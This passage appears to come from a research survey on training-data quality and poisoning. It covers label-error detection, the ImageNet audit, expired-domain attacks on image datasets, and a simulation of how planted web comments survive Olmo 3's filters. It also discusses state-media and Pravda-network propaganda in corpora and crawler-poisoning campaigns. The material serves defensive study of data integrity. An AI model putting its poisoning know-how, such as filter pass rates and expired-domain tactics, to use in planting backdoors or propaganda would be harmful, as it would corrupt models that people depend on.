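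Random variation between training runs also limits these comparisons. For some datasets, the scores of billion-parameter models on most benchmarks had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points between seeds. With that much noise, reliably detecting a one-point effect would take about 32 runs with a source and 32 without it. Leaving out each of 24 topics in turn would take 800 runs. Averaging over many benchmarks reduces the noise, but one source often changes the average by well under a point.

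DataComp-LM reported more encouraging results from larger models. The scores of ten datasets at 412 million parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with their scores at 6.9 billion, and the correlation was 0.96 for scores at 1.4 billion. Neither project tested whether the rankings hold for models as large as the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

### Quality depends on the length of training

Ordinary scaling laws predict a model's loss from its size and the number of training tokens, as if all tokens were equally good. *InfoLaw* also accounts for the quality and repetition of the data. It recommends mixtures weighted towards the highest-quality text for small models or short training runs, and more varied mixtures for larger models or longer runs.

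The supply of good text explains much of this. FineWeb-Edu's 1.3 trillion tokens are more than enough for a small model, but a run of six trillion tokens would go through them 4.6 times. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that up to four passes do little harm and that further passes bring diminishing returns. They therefore cap each source's share at kN/R, where N is the number of tokens in the source, R is the number of tokens in the training run and k is the maximum number of passes.

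Ettinger and colleagues tested the same trade-off with billion-parameter models, imitating the amount of repetition in a full-length run. The table's scores are in bits per byte, which measure how poorly a model predicts correct answers, so lower is better.

| Web pages used | Average repetitions | General questions | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 1.1 | 1.042 | 0.863 | 0.943 |
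| Top 30% | 1.8 | 1.031 | 0.870 | 0.880 |
| Top 10% | 5.6 | 1.041 | 0.858 | 0.939 |
| Top 5% | 11.1 | 1.065 | 0.843 | 0.930 |
| Olmo 3's sliding scale, with more copies of better pages | varies | 1.000 | 0.740 | 0.719 |

No single cutoff was best for all three subjects, and the sliding scale beat every cutoff. A page of middling quality can thus be worth removing from a short training run but keeping in a long one. The power law for poisoned data relates harm only to the poisoned share, but the harm from a mediocre page also depends on what data the developer could replace it with.

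### What the benchmarks miss

A source can raise a benchmark score by containing the test questions. The DataComp-LM team checked for this by retraining without the text that matched MMLU questions. The score rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7%, so leaked questions probably didn't explain the good results. Less obviously, hundreds of comparisons can produce data that suits the chosen benchmarks and little else. The Olmo 3 team set aside four benchmarks and didn't run them on the model until its release.

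The choice of benchmarks also determines which sources look good. Ettinger and colleagues optimised one mixture for general questions, one for mathematics and one for code, and each performed best of the three in its own subject. All three beat the natural mixture in every subject, so the choice of benchmark affects which sources rank best more than which rank worst. But a developer who never tests legal reasoning or Slovak won't notice the loss of the pages that teach them. The DataComp-LM team names fairness, safety and languages other than English as areas for later work.

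Small sources are also hard to judge because they contribute so few tokens. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks make up 0.04% of Olmo 3's pretraining data, or about 1.3 million of the 3 billion tokens in a small run. Removing them might well have no measurable effect on an average score, even if the full-size model learned facts from them that appear nowhere else in its training data.

A developer that stores the small models can run new benchmarks on them later without more training. This would help if the earlier benchmarks neglected a language or subject, but it wouldn't help with a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows. Filters like Olmo 3's also let planted comments through about as often as ordinary ones.

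## Observation of real datasets: label errors, web crawls and incidents

Comparing training runs can show which data helps a model most, but not what is wrong with the rest. Other researchers have looked directly for wrong labels, altered web pages, propaganda and illegal images in datasets that developers use. They can measure a method's precision by checking what it flags. Recall is much harder to measure because the bad data was not planted for a study, so nobody knows how much there is.

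### Finding wrong labels with confident learning

Confident learning flags examples whose labels a model disagrees with. Models are usually surer of some classes than others, so a single cut-off would flag too many examples of one class and too few of another. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, give each class its own threshold:

1. Split the dataset into four parts. Train a model on three of them and use it to predict the labels of the fourth. Repeat this until every example has a prediction from a model that didn't train on it.
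2. For each class, take all the examples with that label and average the probability that the models give to it. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Count an example as a true member of a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If it reaches more than one threshold, pick the class with the highest probability. If it reaches none, leave it out.
4. Scale up the counts so that they match the number of examples with each label.
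5. Add up the estimated errors and flag that many examples, starting with those where the model most strongly prefers another label.

Suppose 1,000 pictures have the label "cat" and 500 have the label "dog". The models' predictions are more confident for cats, so the threshold is 0.8 for cats and 0.6 for dogs. A picture labelled "cat" with a 0.7 probability of being a dog counts as a dog, but a picture labelled "dog" with a 0.7 probability of being a cat counts as neither.

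| Label | Counted as cats | Counted as dogs | Not counted | Estimated cats | Estimated dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (1,000) | 720 | 80 | 200 | 900 | 100 |
| Dog (500) | 20 | 230 | 250 | 40 | 460 |

A tenth of the counted pictures labelled "cat" seem to be dogs, so the method estimates that 100 of all 1,000 pictures with that label are mislabelled. It estimates another 40 errors among the pictures labelled "dog", so it flags 140 pictures in total.

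Training four models, each on three-quarters of the data, takes about three times as much computation as one ordinary training run, regardless of how many labels are wrong. The remaining arithmetic grows in proportion to the number of examples.

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang prove that the method finds all the wrong labels and no others if the model's probabilities are accurate enough and the chance of an error depends only on an example's true class. The second condition allows cats to be mislabelled as dogs more often than as lorries, but requires blurred and sharp pictures of cats to be equally likely to get a wrong label. Real labellers probably do worse on blurred pictures, and an attacker can choose which pictures to mislabel, so the guarantee won't hold exactly in practice.

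Some faults are in the list of classes. The same researchers estimated that 645 ImageNet pictures of missiles had the label "projectile", a broader class that includes missiles. A developer could fix such faults by changing the list instead of relabelling the pictures one by one.

### An audit of ten well-known datasets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag possible label errors in ten datasets that researchers use to compare models. They showed each flagged example to five paid workers and counted it as an error if fewer than three agreed with the original label. For the two largest datasets, QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews, the workers checked only a random sample of the flagged examples.

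| Dataset | Examples | Flagged | Share of checked flags confirmed | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10,000 | 100 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 10,000 | 275 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 10,000 | 2,235 | 26% | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 (photographs) | 29,780 | 2,360 | 19% | 1.54% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 54% | 5.83% |
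| QuickDraw (sketches) | 50.4 million | 6.8 million | 75% | 10.12% |
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 7,532 | 93 | 88% | 1.09% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 1,310 | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | 10.0 million | 533,249 | 73% | 3.90% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 20,371 | 307 | 90% | 1.35% |

On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags they checked, and at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. Precision varied a lot, even between datasets with almost the same estimated error rate. It was twice as high on ImageNet as on CIFAR-100. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the CIFAR-10 errors flagged by confident learning do not closely match the ones people recognise.

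Even at these levels of precision, flagging saves a lot of work. Workers spent about five seconds on each ImageNet picture, so having five workers each check every flagged picture would take 38 hours of combined work, compared with almost 350 hours for the whole set. But the number of flags grows with the dataset. Checking all 6.8 million flagged sketches the same way would take about 24 years of full-time work. A sample of 2,500 was enough to estimate how many of those flags were right.

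The researchers also checked what the method had missed, which few audits do. Experts spent about a minute on each of 934 flagged and 1,000 unflagged ImageNet pictures, and judged 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones wrong. Since about nine in ten pictures were unflagged, the true error rate is probably close to 20%, more than three times the figure in the table. Recall was therefore only about 25%. In more than half of the missed errors, both the original label and another one applied to the picture, so the result depends partly on what counts as an error.

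These errors barely affected the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models. But on the 1,428 pictures where the workers agreed on a different label, correcting the labels nearly reversed the ranking. NASNet, a large model, fell from first to 29th, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at learning the labellers' systematic mistakes. They removed correctly labelled pictures to raise the share of such errors, and calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if that share rose from 2.9% to about 9%.

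Label errors in test and validation sets matter for data valuation and for comparisons of training runs, because both rely on test or validation scores. If the same kind of labeller produced the training and test labels, a source that repeats the test set's mistakes can look better than one with correct labels.

### Links whose contents change

Large image datasets often contain links and captions instead of images, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. By the time a developer downloads the images, a website's owner may have replaced a picture or let the domain expire, allowing someone else to register it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined 13 datasets and found that expired domains hosted between 0.09% and 6.5% of the images. The share was generally higher in older datasets. COYO-700M already had links to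 expired domains on the day of its release, because collecting it had taken nearly a year.

The researchers registered some of the expired domains to find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets. They logged the requests without supplying any images and counted more than 800 downloads in six months.

To check whether someone had already used this weakness, they searched for domains whose owner and images had both changed. In Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million images, one domain with more than ten images matched, and its new owner was only showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, about 175 million of 408 million images had changed within months, so a changed image was very weak evidence of an attack. The team inspected a few thousand of the roughly four million domains with changed images and found nothing malicious. If they had inspected 3,000 at random, they could be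 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 was malicious, which would still allow for about 4,000 malicious domains.

A more reliable defence is to publish a hash of each image when compiling the list. The developer recomputes the hash after downloading and discards any image that doesn't match. The maintainers of six datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them, and the researchers added a checking option to img2dataset, the most popular download program. Hashes only help if they are checked, and although two older face datasets already had them, most of the download programs didn't check them.

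The check also discards a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched the originals. Most of the other 1.8 million had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing or compression. A looser hash that ignores small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a different image that matches the original's hash.

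Wikipedia has a related problem because developers train on periodic copies of it. Vandalism included in a copy stays there even if an editor removes it from the live site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues suggest holding each copy back and applying trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. They estimate that of the bad edits eventually reverted on the English Wikipedia, editors catch about 50% within five minutes and 90% within a day. Common Crawl is harder to protect because it has no trusted earlier version to compare with and no editors who review changes.

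### Where a web pipeline stops unwanted text

A planted comment must pass several stages before it reaches a model. Graf and colleagues looked for comment sections in 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. The table shows the results of each stage in their simulation of Olmo 3's filters, described earlier. The last column shows what happens to a million crawled pages.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left, per million |
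|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Simple rules, such as length and repetition | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| English filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

Removing duplicates did not change the result. The last three stages together give the 5.5% mentioned earlier, and all five give the overall 0.13%.

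Graf and colleagues compare this with Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's data collection. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because Wikipedia's is a share of the documents that passed the filters and the other is a share of crawled pages. Since the filters discard most pages, pages with comments would make up more than 0.13% of the finished dataset. Protecting only a few well-known sources would therefore leave most of the exposure in place.

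Advertisements, by contrast, did not get through, because the pipeline never extracted their text. Developers could remove comments during text extraction too, which would lose some useful discussion but keep the main text. They could also compare successive crawls and flag pages with new comments. Rewriting pages with a language model was less effective. It removed unnatural strings, but about two-thirds of planted claims survived.

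The 3.4% may be too high, because some sites show old comments but block automated posting. The other figures come from a simulation of one pipeline, and commercial developers may filter differently.

### Illegal images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a public collection of more than five billion image links with captions that developers have used to train commercial image models. In 2023, the researcher David Thiel compared hashes of its images with hashes of known child sexual abuse images. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) reports that he identified thousands of abuse images in the dataset. LAION, the organisation behind the dataset, withdrew it in December 2023 and released a cleaned version in August 2024, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025).

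LAION worked on the cleaned version with child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada and the Stanford Internet Observatory. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes how they removed 2,236 links by matching the dataset against more than 16 million hashes of illegal images and web addresses, so nobody had to view the images.

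This is about one link in 2.5 million. Someone inspecting links at random would have had to check more than seven million for a 95% chance of finding one. Matching hashes takes one quick lookup per link and should cause very few false alarms, but it finds only images that investigators have already catalogued, so the number of new or altered images that remain is unknown.

The use of links also made responsibility less clear. *LAION-5B* (2022), the paper that introduced the dataset, stated that people who wanted a picture of themselves removed could ask the website hosting it, because deleting it there would also remove it from the dataset. Deleting the original would not affect copies that developers had already downloaded, or models trained on them. The dataset's creators also offered to remove links on request.

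### State media in web datasets

It is much easier to check where a page came from than whether it is true. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, matched the addresses of state media outlets against FineWeb and its multilingual successor, and found 118 million articles from those outlets. This takes one lookup per page, so it is practical for trillions of tokens. State media made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian ones, a difference that an average over all languages would hide.

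Not all of these pages are propaganda, since the term "state media" also covers independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. The share of English state-media pages that came from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The team attributes the sharp rise at the end of this period mainly to independent publishers blocking web crawlers, which can make a dataset more one-sided without anyone adding anything to it.

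The result also depends on who classifies the outlets. When the database the researchers used reclassified the US government's international broadcaster in 2025, the share of American state media pages counted as controlled rose from zero to 58%. With the 2022 classifications, the worldwide rise is from 33% to 82%.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, searched for copied text instead of web addresses. In CulturaX, a public multilingual dataset, 1.64% of the Chinese documents shared distinctive phrases with media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. A developer who looked only at the overall share would badly underestimate how much of this political material came from the state.

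They also continued training Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on this kind of text. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. This is evidence that the text can influence a model, though the extra training was far more concentrated than ordinary pretraining.

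### The dispute over the Pravda network

The evidence is less complete for the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. The French agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024, and it published about 3.6 million articles that year. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, researchers at the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, argued that the network may be trying to influence chatbots, a tactic they call "LLM grooming". In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers.

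*LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes this. Its researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots several times, from Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a site in the network, often with a warning. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting an answer as repeating a claim even when it identified the claim as disinformation.

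Almost all the citations came in response to narrow questions that reputable sources hardly covered. The researchers see this as evidence for "data voids", in which a chatbot uses a poor source because it can't find a better one. They argue that if the network had groomed the models, its sites would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because successful grooming would also affect narrow questions most if planted claims survive best when little else in the training data contradicts them. The chatbots could also search the web, so a false answer might come from training data, search results or both. Repeating the questions with search turned off would help to separate these sources, but this study used the ordinary public versions of the chatbots.

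DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that some of the network's text did at least reach Common Crawl, an archive that many developers train on, as did material from the Russian broadcaster RT and a Chinese operation called Glassbridge. A major open model could reproduce some of the audited material almost word for word, which strongly suggests that it was trained on that text.

Identifying which site the model learned from is harder. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports NewsGuard's finding that the network copies its articles from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. A model that can recite an article may therefore have seen it on the original site. Blocking the network's domains would also leave the originals in the dataset. None of this evidence measures how much the network has changed any commercial model's answers through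 training.

### Campaigns to poison AI crawlers

Some people now say openly that they want to damage AI models. Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, asks website owners to add hidden links to faulty data for AI crawlers to collect. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the data includes code with logic errors. It wasn't clear how many sites would take part or whether AI companies could easily filter the data out.

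A Reddit group about data poisoning, created in January 2026, had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). AdNews describes one success, in which the group got the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. An AI summary can pick up a false post from search results without any change to the model, so this is not evidence of poisoned training.

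If faulty code harms models by lowering general quality, its effect should depend on its share of the data. Even 1% of a six-trillion-token dataset is 60 billion tokens, which volunteers would find very hard to get past the filters. A campaign aimed at one narrow behaviour might need far less. Neither article reports a measured effect on a trained model.

### What official guidance asks for and what developers disclose

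Official guidance mostly emphasises recording where data came from. Besides the signed logs described earlier, the 2025 data-security guidance from the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and their partners covers expired domains. Like Carlini and colleagues, it recommends that curators publish hashes and developers check them after downloading.

The European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Article 10 requires developers to manage how they collect data and where it comes from, and to use training, validation and test data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. Neither article sets a maximum error rate or a minimum recall for detectors. These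 omissions seem to leave developers a lot of latitude, since the ImageNet audit's estimated error rate more than tripled once experts also checked the unflagged pictures.

Developers vary in how much they disclose. The Olmo 3 team published its data and filtering code, which let Graf and colleagues measure each stage. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports blocking domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and filtering Russian-language text by topic. The model's developers knew of no earlier language model whose training data had gone through this kind of propaganda filter. Other developers may block the same sites without announcing it, and outsiders can't check unless the training data is public.

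### Bad data that nobody has found

Which bad data gets reported depends on where and how people look. Hash matching finds images that are already catalogued, and address matching finds outlets already on a list. Most of these discoveries were in public datasets, which anyone can examine, so they don't show that private datasets are cleaner.

Checking a random sample of unflagged data can correct for common faults that flagging missed, as it did for ImageNet, but it doesn't work for rare ones. If inspectors checked 1,000 unflagged links from LAION-5B and found nothing illegal, as many as 16 million illegal images could still remain, at 95% confidence.

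Publicity can also make a threat look larger than it is. People who run poisoning campaigns publicize them to attract supporters, and *LLMs grooming or data voids?* notes that Russian disinformation campaigns often exaggerate their own influence. An attacker with a working backdoor, however, has good reason to hide it. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset, possibly because nobody had tried or because any such attack had gone unnoticed.
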